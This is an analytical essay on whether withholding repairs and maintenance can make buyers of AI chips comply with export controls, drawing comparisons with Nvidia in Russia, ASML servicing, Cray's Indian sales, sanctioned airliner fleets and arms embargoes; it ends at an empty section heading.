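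It can't simply turn to the same shops, either. If the 10,000-chip company were in Malaysia, sending its failed H100s to Shenzhen would be an export to China, which needs a license. A company that hoped to regain its standing with BIS would be unlikely to risk sending them without one, but a company that had given up on buying American chips might. It might also pay repairers to come to Malaysia, though the people who spoke to Reuters were wary of attracting attention from American or Chinese officials.

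The company could also try to build up its own repair staff. The larger Shenzhen firm reached 500 repairs a month less than a year after it started on AI chips, but it had long experience with similar boards and worked in a center of the electronics industry. In a country with no such trade, the same progress would probably take longer. The company could wait for its staff to learn if the failure rate were 1 percent, but at 9 percent it would lose about 1,650 chips over two years of learning.

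China may eventually provide a better comparison. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, reported in September that Nvidia had sent some AI chips to China under tightly controlled terms. Those buyers presumably have official support that they could lose, and they can use the same repair shops.

### Nvidia's exit from Russia

Russian companies were closer to the position of a licensed buyer, because many had bought their Nvidia chips openly and expected support for them. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an Nvidia spokesperson said, "We are not selling into Russia". Tom's Hardware reported that the decision covered all of Nvidia's products and that the company didn't elaborate on its reasons. Nvidia closed its Russian office that October.

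The clearest loss was in virtualization software. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in 2022 that Nvidia had stopped selling and renewing licenses for Grid, which lets cloud-gaming companies share one graphics card among several players. According to Andreikovets, in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, a server with two cards could serve eight players at once with the licenses but only two without them. A company without licenses would therefore need four times as many servers for the same number of customers. Cloud-gaming prices in Russia began to rise.

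Chip failures alone would take about 15 years to do that much damage, even at 9 percent a year. But a company training AI models on whole servers doesn't need these licenses and would have lost nothing. According to Tech Beastz (2022), a blog relaying Kommersant, Nvidia didn't block licenses that customers had already bought, so the gaming companies may have had some time to adjust.

In the first months after Nvidia's withdrawal, the same reports predicted trouble for the supercomputers of the bank Sberbank, the internet company Yandex and the telecoms operator MTS, without giving figures. A later count of the chips still working in those machines would be the best available evidence on how lawful buyers cope with a sudden cut-off, but neither the companies nor the press reports provide one.

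Nvidia apparently kept letting Russians download its drivers. In October 2024, *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* (Volokita, 2024) reported that people in Russia and Belarus could no longer get drivers for gaming cards from Nvidia's website or app. They could still get them through a VPN, which made them appear to be in another country. The block lasted about a day. *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (www1.ru, 2024) presumed that it was a technical error, though Nvidia had not explained it.

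The complaints suggest that Russians had been downloading drivers normally for two and a half years after Nvidia stopped selling to them. A deliberate ban would have achieved little, because Nvidia's data-center drivers are free downloads too, and one person with a VPN can download one copy and install it on thousands of chips.

New chips also kept arriving through middlemen. GamersNexus notes that Nvidia's products still reach Russia, and a trader in Shenzhen told The Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years. If this one seller's account is accurate, his sales to Russians began around the time Nvidia left Russia.

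The Russian case gives at most some idea of *C*, the buyer's loss from a cut-off. It provides no evidence about whether the threat of such a loss makes buyers keep their promises, because no Russian company could have kept Nvidia's support by following a license condition.

### Why chip factories need their suppliers more

Unlike finished chips, the machines that make them depend on regular expert attention. A lithography machine prints a circuit onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time by shining light through a patterned plate. Each layer must line up with those below it to within a few nanometers, or millionths of a millimeter. The alignment slowly drifts as the lenses warm up, moving parts wear and the light source ages, until someone measures and corrects it.

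If the drift is steady, the alignment error after *t* days is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ + *rt*

where *e*₀ is the error just after calibration and *r* is the daily drift. The machine stays within its permitted error *E* until *t* = (*E* − *e*₀) / *r*. Suppose that *E* is 2.5 nanometers, *e*₀ is 1.5 and the drift is 0.05 a day. The machine then needs attention after 20 days, even if no part of it has broken. (The numbers are only illustrative, and real machines correct part of the drift automatically.)

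Small faults also multiply, because a chip is usable only if every layer comes out right. If each layer succeeds with probability *y*, and there are *L* layers, the share of good chips is

*Y* = *y*^*L*

If a chip has 40 layers and each layer succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, 82 percent of the chips work. If poor maintenance lowers the success rate to 98 percent per layer, only 45 percent work, so the factory loses almost half its output of working chips even though every machine is still running.

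An AI chip doesn't drift like this because it handles data as ones and zeros, so slight physical changes don't affect its results until they are large enough to cause an error. It therefore keeps most of its computing capacity until it breaks, and the chips around it can keep working after that. In a factory, every wafer has to pass through every kind of machine, so the whole line may have to wait for one broken machine.

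Withdrawing engineers is therefore a stronger threat against a chip factory than against a data center. Vendors have withdrawn engineers from two Chinese memory makers, with very different results.

In October 2018, BIS put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers within days, while Jinhua was still preparing to mass-produce its first memory chips. Its Taiwanese partner, UMC, also suspended their joint work. Jinhua's plans stalled, and it never became the large producer its backers had intended.

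YMTC, which makes flash memory for phones and storage drives, lost its American engineers in October 2022, after new US rules restricted Americans from helping make advanced chips in China. BIS added YMTC to the Entity List that December. But its factory was already producing in volume, and its staff had years of experience with the machines. YMTC stayed in business, and by 2023 consumers could buy drives containing its 232-layer memory, which was among the most advanced on the market.

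Neither case shows the effect of losing engineers alone, because Jinhua lost new machines, parts and a partner at the same time, and YMTC could still turn to suppliers from other countries for some of its equipment. Accounts of both withdrawals also come largely from press reports, many of which cite unnamed people. Still, the difference between how the factory being set up and the one already running fared seems too large to be chance. Cutting off support would probably also harm a cluster most before Nvidia's engineers finish installing it.

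### The dispute over ASML

The most important supplier of lithography machines, ASML, is Dutch, so Washington can't withdraw the company's engineers as easily as American ones. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and it hasn't been able to sell them to China since 2019. Chinese factories rely on its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The most capable of these are immersion machines, which print finer detail by placing a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

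The Dutch government at first restricted only the supply of new machines. In its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a license to ship two immersion models, affecting a small number of customers in China. By April 2024, according to Fortune (2024), the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect.

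For a time the Dutch seemed ready to agree. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that the government would not renew ASML's licenses to maintain its best DUV machines in China and supply parts for them. American politicians were still trying to restrict servicing two years later, so any Dutch measures evidently fell short of what Washington wanted.

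The latest attempt is the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026. Van Gerven explains in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026) that it would ban exports of all immersion machines to China and further restrict servicing there. The bill gives allies a chance to adopt matching controls and lets the United States act alone if they don't. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) describes it as part of a wider shift from controlling new machines to controlling maintenance and parts. The bill targets equipment for which China has no stable domestic source.

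The bill would hurt ASML as well as its customers. The company could lose up to $9 billion in sales of new machines and servicing, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) reports that the Dutch government could face American sanctions if it refused to cooperate.

In November 2026, the Dutch government publicly called the bill's reach over ASML's business in China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would not be dictated to (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On December 8, IO+ reported that the bill might not pass until 2027 (*U.S. law affecting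 ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

The United States first pressed publicly for an end to servicing more than two and a half years ago. Chinese factories have since had time to stockpile parts, train their own engineers and develop domestic machines. A threat to end servicing loses much of its force if it takes years to carry out, even when the equipment needs constant care.

The US government would face fewer obstacles to cutting off support for AI chips, since Nvidia and Supermicro are both American companies. But if foreign governments refused to restrict the other firms that maintain a cluster, its owner would be able to keep it running longer.

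### Supercomputers with the vendor's staff on site

In the 1980s the United States used vendor support to supervise buyers as well as to pressure them. Japan learned to build supercomputers early in the decade, and in 1984 the US government negotiated a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" to control exports to other countries. Johnston (*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, 1998) judges that the system worked until the middle or end of the decade. The machines were large and few, and they needed the vendor's help for so long that a buyer could hardly acquire and run one in secret.

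India was the first developing country allowed to buy an American supercomputer, Cray Research's XMP-14. It had wanted the XMP-24, which has two processors instead of one, but the US government did not consider that model releasable, according to an Indian minister's written answer in the Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). The $20 million sale went ahead under two agreements, one covering the computer and the other setting guidelines for future exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. NCMRWF, the weather center that used the machine, dedicated it in March 1989.

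A list of possible license conditions shows how strict a safeguard plan could be. It appears in Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the agency that later became BIS. The list dates from after India's purchase, so India's own terms may have differed. The exporter could have to do the following:

- station its own representatives at the computer, or keep them readily available
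- carry out all maintenance
- keep spare parts on site to a minimum, in an area that only its representatives could enter
- keep the source code of the operating system to itself

Guards working under the representatives' guidance would read the usage logs every day and could stop a program mid-run to inspect it. An independent consultant would audit the site every quarter. In response to a violation, the government could withhold spare parts or refuse licenses for more.

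In the leverage formula, the resident staff raised *p*, because they would probably see a breach, and the exporter's monopoly on maintenance raised *C*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program raises *p* only a little, because it doesn't identify the customer or inspect the work.

Some evidence suggests that India kept to its conditions. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes an Indian newspaper report that the weather center turned away scientists who wanted to use its Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray's officials cited the story as proof that safeguards worked, but they also wanted to sell India another machine. The story doesn't show that anyone feared losing Cray's maintenance. The machine was under direct American security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, 1996, *Fray over Cray*), and this supervision may have been enough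 by itself.

The second sale was of a $10 million computer that Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials spent two years arguing over how to keep India from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then the machine's technology was 11 years old, and Cray couldn't find another buyer.

India had meanwhile spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Within three years its scientists had a working machine, which India could use for nuclear work without anyone's permission. Auerbach reports that the latest Param sold for $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though much less powerful than Cray's best.

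Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reports that the Indian government also asked an aerospace laboratory to build a standby for the country's first Cray. The laboratory's machine cost 5 million rupees, compared with 200 million for the Cray, and its makers claimed it had the same computing power.

The substitutes were less convenient than those comparisons suggest. Lokesh Bhasin, an engineer who had worked on moving the weather center's programs to the Param, told Martin and Raghuram that the machine didn't give exact results or run stably. Bhasin had since joined Cray's parent company, and the head of the Param project disputed his account. But India still wanted Cray's products, even though its homemade machines had freed it from needing Cray's support. Its main nuclear research center, which had built its own supercomputer, was planning to buy a Cray in 1996 for its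 high-speed work.

The same technical change undid the safeguards elsewhere, because buyers who could combine ordinary computers into a powerful one no longer needed a vendor's engineers in the building. An American industry group complained in 1993 that people could turn mid-range workstations into supercomputers like "a Lego set", according to Johnston. The government repeatedly raised the performance level at which its controls applied. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that after the January 1996 increase, exporters sent computers to China and Russia without licenses, 17 of them illegally.

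Congress then tightened the rules, but officials had trouble checking so many machines. The United States exported 390 high-performance computers in fiscal year 1998, and the Commerce Department had completed only 27 percent of the required checks when GAO, the congressional auditor, published *Export Controls*. All 104 completed checks were favorable. One resident engineer can watch a single Cray, but hundreds of smaller computers at different sites would need far more people.

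The standard terms have since largely dropped the role of vendor staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a plan on its website in 2008, relies on the buyer's own guards and logs, with inspections by American officials. A signed promise was enough for most commercial buyers. The regulations still require a safeguard plan for high-performance computers going to certain countries, according to the August 2026 text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*.

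BIS could bring back the stricter version for AI data centers by writing it into new licenses. It suits AI clusters better than it suited the small computers of the 1990s, because so much computing power is again in one place. Ten resident engineers at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, less than 0.5% of the cost of building the 10,000-chip data center. If they alone could handle the spare parts, the owner would find it harder to prepare for a cut-off.

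Buyers might not accept such terms. Lisa Kjaer, who handled international trade for Cray, said the company's computers were better than India's own, but not by enough to overcome India's anger at losing control over how it used them. How a buyer of AI chips would react probably depends on how good the alternatives are when it signs the contract.

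## Airliners cut off from parts and maintenance

India built a substitute for its Cray within three years. Hardly any country can build a substitute for a modern airliner, which also needs far more upkeep than a computer. Withdrawing support should therefore be most likely to change a buyer's behavior in aviation.

### Why an airliner needs its maker

Some parts of an airliner have to come off while they still work. Engine makers limit the rotating disks inside a jet engine to a fixed number of flights, because every flight strains the metal and a disk that bursts can destroy the aircraft. The time left before an airline must replace such a part is

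*t* = (*L* − *n*) / *c*

where *L* is the limit in flights, *n* is the number the part has already made and *c* is the number it makes each year. For illustration, a disk with a limit of 20,000 flights that has made 12,000 can stay in use for another five years and four months at 1,500 flights a year, or eight years at 1,000. An airline that loses its supplier can therefore buy time by flying less.

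Airliners also need an inspection called a C check every 18 to 24 months and a much more thorough one, the D check, every 6 to 12 years, according to Odessa Journal's *Over the course of a year Russian airlines have lost nearly 60*. In a D check, mechanics take much of the aircraft apart to look for cracks and corrosion.

Airlines send engines to specialized repair shops, which need the manufacturer's tools and repair data. Few companies make airliner engines, so the United States could press China in 2025 by suspending engine exports to the Chinese aircraft maker COMAC. Manufacturers also revise their manuals as they discover new problems, and regulators order airlines to make the most urgent fixes.

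Airlines must keep records of all this work. Many parts have a limited life that the airline has to log, and a jet that has been stripped and reassembled may lack the records it needs to return to the world market, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia starts stripping jetliners for parts as sanctions bite* (2022), a Reuters report. Foreign regulators and leasing companies are unlikely to accept a part without records, even if it works.

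### Russia's fleet since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, foreign models made up more than 80 percent of the fleet of Russia's 20 largest airlines, according to the Kennan Institute, an American research center on Russia. The United States and the European Union banned the supply of aircraft, parts and maintenance. According to *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions* (Varon, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), Airbus announced that it had suspended support and spare parts, and Boeing did the same.

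Counts of the fleet at that time vary. According to Gebicki's *Russian airlines' leased planes*, the data company Cirium put it at 980 commercial aircraft, 515 of which belonged to foreign leasing companies. Aviacionaldia reported that Russia's transport minister gave a total of 1,367 planes, a figure that presumably includes many small ones. The table separates official figures from press and industry estimates.

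| Year | Official figures | Press and industry estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 78 planes seized abroad | About 50 Aeroflot planes idle in August, 15% of its fleet |
| 2023 | No comparable figure | 467 Airbus and Boeing jets operating in March, down from 544 a year earlier |
| 2024 | 58 aircraft retired after accidents or because airlines couldn't repair them | 34 of 66 jets in the Airbus A320neo family grounded in November |
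| 2025 | 47 of 1,135 planes grounded by repair problems in October | No comparable count |
| 2026 | No comparable figure | 130 of 673 planes at the 11 largest airlines grounded in June |

Russian airlines' loss of Western jets in the first year probably had little to do with maintenance. *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts* (Philip, 2023) cites Cirium data showing 77 fewer Airbus and Boeing jets in operation, almost exactly the number seized abroad.

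The figures of 4 percent for 2025 and 19 percent for 2026 measure different things. The aviation agency Rosaviatsia counted only planes that couldn't fly because of faults and repair difficulties, according to www1.ru (2025). The newspaper Kommersant counted every idle plane, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026), and experts consider about 10 percent normal in summer. About 63 more planes than usual were therefore idle, which is not very far from the 47 that officials had admitted to eight months before.

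Forecasts that Russia's civilian fleet would collapse have been inaccurate. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said the fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025). In March 2026, Rosaviatsia still counted 1,191 planes at commercial airlines (www1.ru, 2026), and far fewer than half of those were out of use.

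### Stripped planes and smuggled parts

In June 2022 the Russian government advised airlines to take some aircraft apart for spares, so that two-thirds of the foreign fleet could keep flying through 2025. Sources told Reuters that by August Aeroflot was dismantling a nearly new Airbus A350. One source doubted that parts would arrive from abroad, saying that each part has its own number and that neither China nor Dubai would knowingly supply a Russian airline.

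That prediction was wrong. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found about 4,000 shipments of Airbus and Boeing parts to Russia between February 2022 and September 2024, worth around €1 billion, according to Air Data News' *Russia reportedly received €1 billion in spare parts*. More than 360 companies took part, and about a third of the exports came from the United Arab Emirates. Yle's total is probably too low, because Reuters had counted more, $1.2 billion in 14 months, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russian airlines continue to import Western spare parts for aircraft maintenance* (2023).

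BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025*, by a Ukrainian monitoring group, describes how suppliers to Russia shifted to Indian middlemen after Western governments pressured dealers in the Emirates and Turkey. In one sale, a cockpit display worth $500,000 went from the United States to India and on to Russia, and the middlemen took a modest commission of $60,000, or 12 percent.

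Pobeda, Aeroflot's low-cost subsidiary, shows how well taking parts from other aircraft can work with an older design. All 42 of its Boeing 737s were flying in summer 2026. In 2025, Aeroflot agreed to take over eight Boeings, including six 737s, from a cargo airline as a source of parts for its subsidiaries, in a deal worth about $130 million, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Sanctions and Cannibalism Are Destroying russia's Civil Aviation* (2025). If all six 737s went to Pobeda, it would have one donor for every seven planes it flies.

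Aeroflot spent 7.27 billion rubles (about $94 million) maintaining its aircraft and engines in the first quarter of 2026, excluding its subsidiaries. That was 2.2 times as much as a year earlier, while its fuel bill rose by 2 percent, according to www1.ru's *"Aeroflot" Spends Billions on Airbus and Boeing, Without Waiting for MC-21* (2026).

### The engines nobody in Russia could fix

The cut-off did the most damage where a new design had a defect. In 2023 the parent company of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney found a flaw in the metal of certain parts, and airlines had to remove and inspect engines early. The flaw grounded hundreds of jets worldwide, but most airlines could send their engines to approved shops. Russian airlines could not, and by November 2024 they had grounded about half of their A320neo-family jets, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia's Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded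 Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2024).

Most of the trouble fell on S7, Russia's largest private airline. The other big airlines fly the same Airbus models with LEAP engines from another maker, CFM, which give less trouble, according to www1.ru's *В России перестал летать каждый второй Airbus neo* (2024). In June 2026, engine problems still grounded 32 of S7's 104 planes, all of them A320neos, according to Teraz.sk's *Médiá* (2026). More than a year and a half of smuggling and improvisation had apparently fixed very few of them. S7 had expected to start scrapping the grounded jets in 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Foreign Airlines Offer to Operate Grounded Airbus Jets for Russia* (2025).

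Old designs can cause trouble too. In March 2026, Rosaviatsia shortened the term of another airline's operating certificate, Azur Air's, after a series of incidents with its 757s and 767s, models that Boeing developed in the 1970s and 1980s (Charter97, 2026).

### Safety

The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe used data from a channel that monitors incidents to count malfunctions that led to cancellations or emergency landings. It found more than 800 in the first 11 months of 2025, up from just over 200 in the same period of 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). Aircraft don't usually become four times less reliable in a year, so part of the rise may come from more thorough reporting.

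Crashes had killed 53 people by October 2025, according to official figures, and 48 of them died on an Antonov An-24 built in the Soviet Union in 1976. Investigators thought crew error was the most likely cause of that crash. It is poor evidence about the effect of losing Western parts, although BlackSeaNews reports that later inspections found the airline had falsified its maintenance logs. A country that accepts more risk can keep more planes flying, so the number of groundings understates the harm from a cut-off.

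### Did the cut-off work?

Passenger traffic has fallen modestly. Russian airlines carried 108.9 million passengers in 2025, 2.5 percent fewer than in 2024, and filled 89.5 percent of their seats, according to Interfax's *Russian airlines see overall passenger traffic fall 2.5%* (2026). They carried more than 120 million in 2019, according to DW. Some of the drop since 2019 comes from the loss of routes to Europe and the closure of airports near Ukraine. The transport minister also cited closed airports and airspace restrictions when he forecast no growth for 2026 (Interfax, *Transport Ministry expects Russian airlines' passenger traffic to remain at 2025 level*, 2026). A Russian newspaper blamed the 2025 decline on the shrinking fleet, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians bring back 30-year-old planes due to aircraft shortage* (2026). The minister has an obvious reason to prefer his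 explanation, but the two causes can't be separated with the published figures.

The ban on new aircraft may now hurt Russia more than the ban on maintenance. Planes are so full that airlines can't grow without more of them. Russia has returned to service Soviet- and Russian-made jets up to 30 years old (The Moscow Times, *Russia Restores Old Planes to Address Growing Airline Fleet Shortages*, 2026). It has asked to lease Vietnamese airliners with their crews (Euronews, *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart*, 2026) and plans a ticket fee to fund its own aircraft industry (Euronews, *Russia plans ticket fee to bankroll struggling aircraft industry*, 2026).

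Russia didn't change its policy and was still at war in Ukraine in autumn 2026. As with Nvidia's Russian customers, though, this is a weak test of whether threatening to withdraw support works, because the airlines could have done nothing to keep theirs. The government could have ended the war, but it was willing to accept far worse harm than a shortage of engines.

### Iran's decades without support

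American restrictions have kept Iran's airlines short of parts for most of the period since the 1979 revolution. The airlines have kept flying by using smuggled parts and parts taken from other aircraft. In January 2019, an Iranian airline operated the world's last scheduled Boeing 727 passenger flight, more than three decades after Boeing stopped building the model.

Iran's capacity fell much further than Russia's has so far. In December 2021 an official of the Association of Iranian Airlines said over half of the country's airliners, more than 170, were grounded for lack of parts, particularly engines. Airline officials who want sanctions lifted have reason to stress the damage, but if the figure is even roughly right, a support cut-off can eventually ground half a fleet. The cut-off had lasted decades by then, and it also kept Iran from replacing old aircraft. American and Israeli attacks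 on Iran since 2025 make more recent counts hard to interpret.

When Iran limited its nuclear program, it regained some support for its airliners as part of the bargain. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, the United States licensed safety-related parts and repairs for Iranian airliners, and Boeing sold Iran Air manuals and charts in 2014. Under the full nuclear deal, Iran Air ordered 80 planes from Boeing, 100 from Airbus and 20 from the turboprop maker ATR. Relief for airlines was minor compared with relief on oil sales and frozen bank accounts, so it can explain only a small part of Iran's concessions.

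Iran Air had received no Boeings, three Airbuses and eight ATRs when President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and his administration announced that it would revoke the licenses. ATR delivered five more aircraft before sanctions returned that August. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits, which it did not begin to exceed until 2019. The loss of 184 aircraft was a large supply cut-off, but it gave Iran no reason to comply because it came while Iran was already complying.

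A denial order, the most complete legal tool for cutting off support, raised costs for Mahan Air, a private Iranian airline, for years without changing what it did. BIS first issued a temporary denial order against the airline in 2008 and has renewed it repeatedly. In 2011 the US Treasury accused Mahan of carrying fighters and weapons for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The airline kept flying and, according to American officials, kept doing this work. In 2015 it obtained nine used Airbus jets through an Iraqi airline.

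### Belarus and the price of restoring support

Belarus forced down a Ryanair airliner in May 2021 to arrest a journalist on board. The European Union responded by closing its airspace to Belarusian airlines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States cut off parts and services for Belavia, the Belarusian state airline, and in June 2022 BIS issued a temporary denial order against it.

Belavia's fleet shrank, though closed airspace and the return of leased planes probably mattered more than missing parts. The airline also found ways around the sanctions. In 2024 it acquired three Airbus A330s through a company in Gambia.

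The Belarusian government changed little under this pressure. Then, in September 2025, Belarus released 52 prisoners, and an American envoy announced that Belavia could again buy parts and service for its aircraft, including its Boeings. The offer to restore support seems to have produced a concession that three years of withholding it had not.

The comparison somewhat overstates the offer's effect. Parts were worth bargaining for only because the United States had withheld them. Belarus had also been freeing prisoners in batches since mid-2024, and its president wanted better relations with Washington for many reasons. More than 1,000 political prisoners remained in jail after the September release, and Belarus stayed allied with Russia. That December it freed another 123 people when the United States lifted sanctions on potash, a fertilizer ingredient that is one of Belarus's main exports.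 This release was larger than September's, apparently because the reward was larger.

Still, the Belarusian deal tied the return of parts to a specific act, which the sanctions on Russia's airlines did not. BIS could make a similar offer to an operator of AI chips that had lost support, for instance by allowing repairs again once the operator removed a barred customer and admitted inspectors. However, buyers might come to see a cut-off as temporary and violations as something to bargain with, just as Belarus could arrest more people and negotiate over their release.

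### From aircraft to AI chips

Most of the differences between airliners and AI chips make a support cut-off weaker against a data center.

| | Airliners | AI chips | Leverage over the chip buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | Many parts reach a fixed limit while still working | Chips run until they fail | Weaker |
| Safety certification | A regulator can ground a working plane | A cluster needs no certificate to run | Weaker |
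| Interchangeable parts | One missing part can ground a plane | Thousands of identical chips, most of which keep working when one fails | Weaker |
| Ease of smuggling | Heavy engines and numbered parts, but a large used market | Small and light, but the newest are scarce | Weaker for old chips, uncertain for new ones |
| Obsolescence | Decades of useful life | Newer models overtake them within a few years | Weaker for support, stronger for supply |

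Wear has a smaller effect than it first appears. Russian airlines retire 2–3 percent of their aircraft a year, according to the newspaper report that Ukrainska Pravda relays, and the best estimates of AI chip failure rates are 1–3 percent. But the airlines keep retirements that low with smuggled parts and sharply rising maintenance bills, while the chip estimates assume no repairs.

Certification gives less leverage than it seems to, even over airlines. Russia introduced its own maintenance rules in March 2025 and certified more than 120 organizations under them that year, according to the Russian Ministry of Transport's *Доклад о результатах деятельности Министерства транспорта Российской Федерации за 2025 год* (2026). A government that controls its own regulator can keep planes flying at home, and only countries that receive those planes can object. For a data center, the nearest equivalent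 to those countries is a customer that insists on up-to-date security.

The 10,000-chip company can get interchangeable parts more easily than Aeroflot could, largely because it has more identical machines. Aeroflot had seven A350s, so stripping one removed a seventh of that fleet. The chip company has 1,250 identical servers, so stripping one removes less than a tenth of a percent of its capacity.

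Smuggling is harder to compare across the two industries. A technician can carry an AI chip module by hand, while an airliner's engine weighs more than two metric tons. But thousands of 737s and A320s are in service worldwide, and dealers can buy used parts for them almost anywhere. BlackSeaNews puts middlemen's commissions on expensive aircraft parts at 10–15 percent, whereas traders in Shenzhen ask five to seven times the American price for the newest AI servers. That markup reflects demand for new chips rather than the cost of smuggling them. As data centers elsewhere replace their H100s, spares should become cheaper and easier to find, which would weaken the threat to withhold repairs for that model.

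Obsolescence has the largest effect. If a fleet of airliners and a cluster of chips each lost 3 percent of their working units a year, 53 percent of the airliners would be gone after 25 years. Only 14 percent of the chips would be gone after five years, when the owner may want to replace them anyway. Iran shows what a support cut-off can do over decades, but few AI chips will stay valuable for that long. Because chips become obsolete sooner, cutting off the supply of new ones would also hurt a buyer sooner than cutting off new aircraft would hurt an airline.

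S7's engine trouble is the main reason not to dismiss the threat. Like the A320neo, the 72-chip rack is a recent design with more parts that only its maker understands. If a serious defect appeared in these racks soon after a cut-off, the owner could lose much of its capacity at once, as S7 did. An owner of older eight-chip servers would be closer to Pobeda's position.

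## Arms suppliers' influence through maintenance

Fighter aircraft need even more upkeep than airliners, and far fewer countries can make advanced ones. If threatening to cut off support can make foreign governments keep their promises, arms sales should provide some of the best examples. The table lists cases in which the United States withheld arms or support.

| Buyer | What the United States withheld | When | What it obtained |
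|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Arms and parts | 1975–1978 | No withdrawal from Cyprus |
| Iran | Arms and parts, including those for its F-14 fighters | Since 1979 | The release of three hostages, for secretly relaxing the ban |
| Pakistan | New F-16 fighters and most military aid | 1990–2001 | No end to the nuclear program |
| Indonesia | Arms, parts and training | 1999–2005 | Possibly the admission of peacekeepers, but no lasting convictions of officers |
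| Israel | Cooperation on new weapons | 2005 | A say over Israel's arms sales to China |
| Saudi Arabia | Some bombs and refueling, but not maintenance | At times from 2016 to 2024 | Possibly a truce around one port |

### Iran's F-14s

Iran received 79 American F-14s before its 1979 revolution. That November, after militants took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter stopped all military shipments to Iran. Iran kept some of the jets flying through an eight-year war with Iraq by stripping others for parts, making simple components and buying the rest through smugglers. Estimates of how many could fly at once vary widely, but Iran still had working F-14s in 2022, when one crashed near Isfahan.

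The parts had some value in bargaining. Carter offered to deliver the equipment Iran had paid for if it freed the hostages, but the deal that freed them in January 1981 centered on frozen Iranian assets. In 1985 and 1986, President Reagan's officials secretly sold Iran missiles and missile parts, hoping to free Americans held in Lebanon. The kidnappers released three hostages, but Lebanese groups seized three more in 1986.

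Only the United States and Iran operated the F-14, so Washington could also shrink the supply of used parts. After the US Navy retired the aircraft in 2006, the Pentagon stopped selling surplus parts and scrapped most of the remaining jets. Doing the same with H100 chips would be much harder because companies in many countries own them.

### Indonesia's embargo

In September 1999, militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people in East Timor, which had just voted for independence. President Clinton cut military ties within days, and on September 12 Indonesia agreed to admit peacekeepers. Its aircraft would not yet have broken down for lack of spare parts. Indonesia also had a more pressing reason to agree, because it was recovering from a financial crisis and risked losing international loans.

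The embargo that followed was a better test of withholding maintenance as leverage. Congress wanted Indonesia to punish the officers responsible for the violence. By the end of 2004, most of Indonesia's American C-130 transport planes could not fly, but its courts had not upheld any officer's conviction. Indonesia had also bought four Russian fighters.

The United States then eased its restrictions in stages. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, it supplied C-130 parts so that Indonesia could deliver relief. In November 2005, it waived the remaining restrictions on national security grounds, although Indonesia had not met the conditions. If a buyer can wait several years, the supplier's priorities may change before the buyer gives in.

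### Saudi Arabia's foreign mechanics

The United States provides 70 percent of Saudi Arabia's weapons, according to *The Impact of U.S. Arms Sales on National and Global Security* (Hartung, 2022). Britain is another major supplier, and contractors from both countries help maintain the Saudi air force. In 2019 a technician for the British company BAE Systems told Channel 4's *Dispatches* that Saudi jets would stop flying within one to two weeks if BAE's staff left. By contrast, a company with 10,000 AI chips would lose only about 4 to 35 of them to failures in two weeks.

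Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen in 2015, killing thousands of civilians, but neither supplier withdrew its maintenance staff. The United States held back some guided bombs in 2016 and stopped refueling Saudi jets in November 2018. In 2021 it announced that it would end support for offensive operations, but American maintenance continued.

In December 2018, the warring sides in Yemen agreed to a truce around the port of Hodeidah. The end of refueling may have contributed, but Saudi Arabia was also under pressure because its agents had murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi two months earlier. The suppliers never used their strongest threat, so the case provides little evidence of how Saudi Arabia would have responded to it.

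### Monitoring teams in Pakistan

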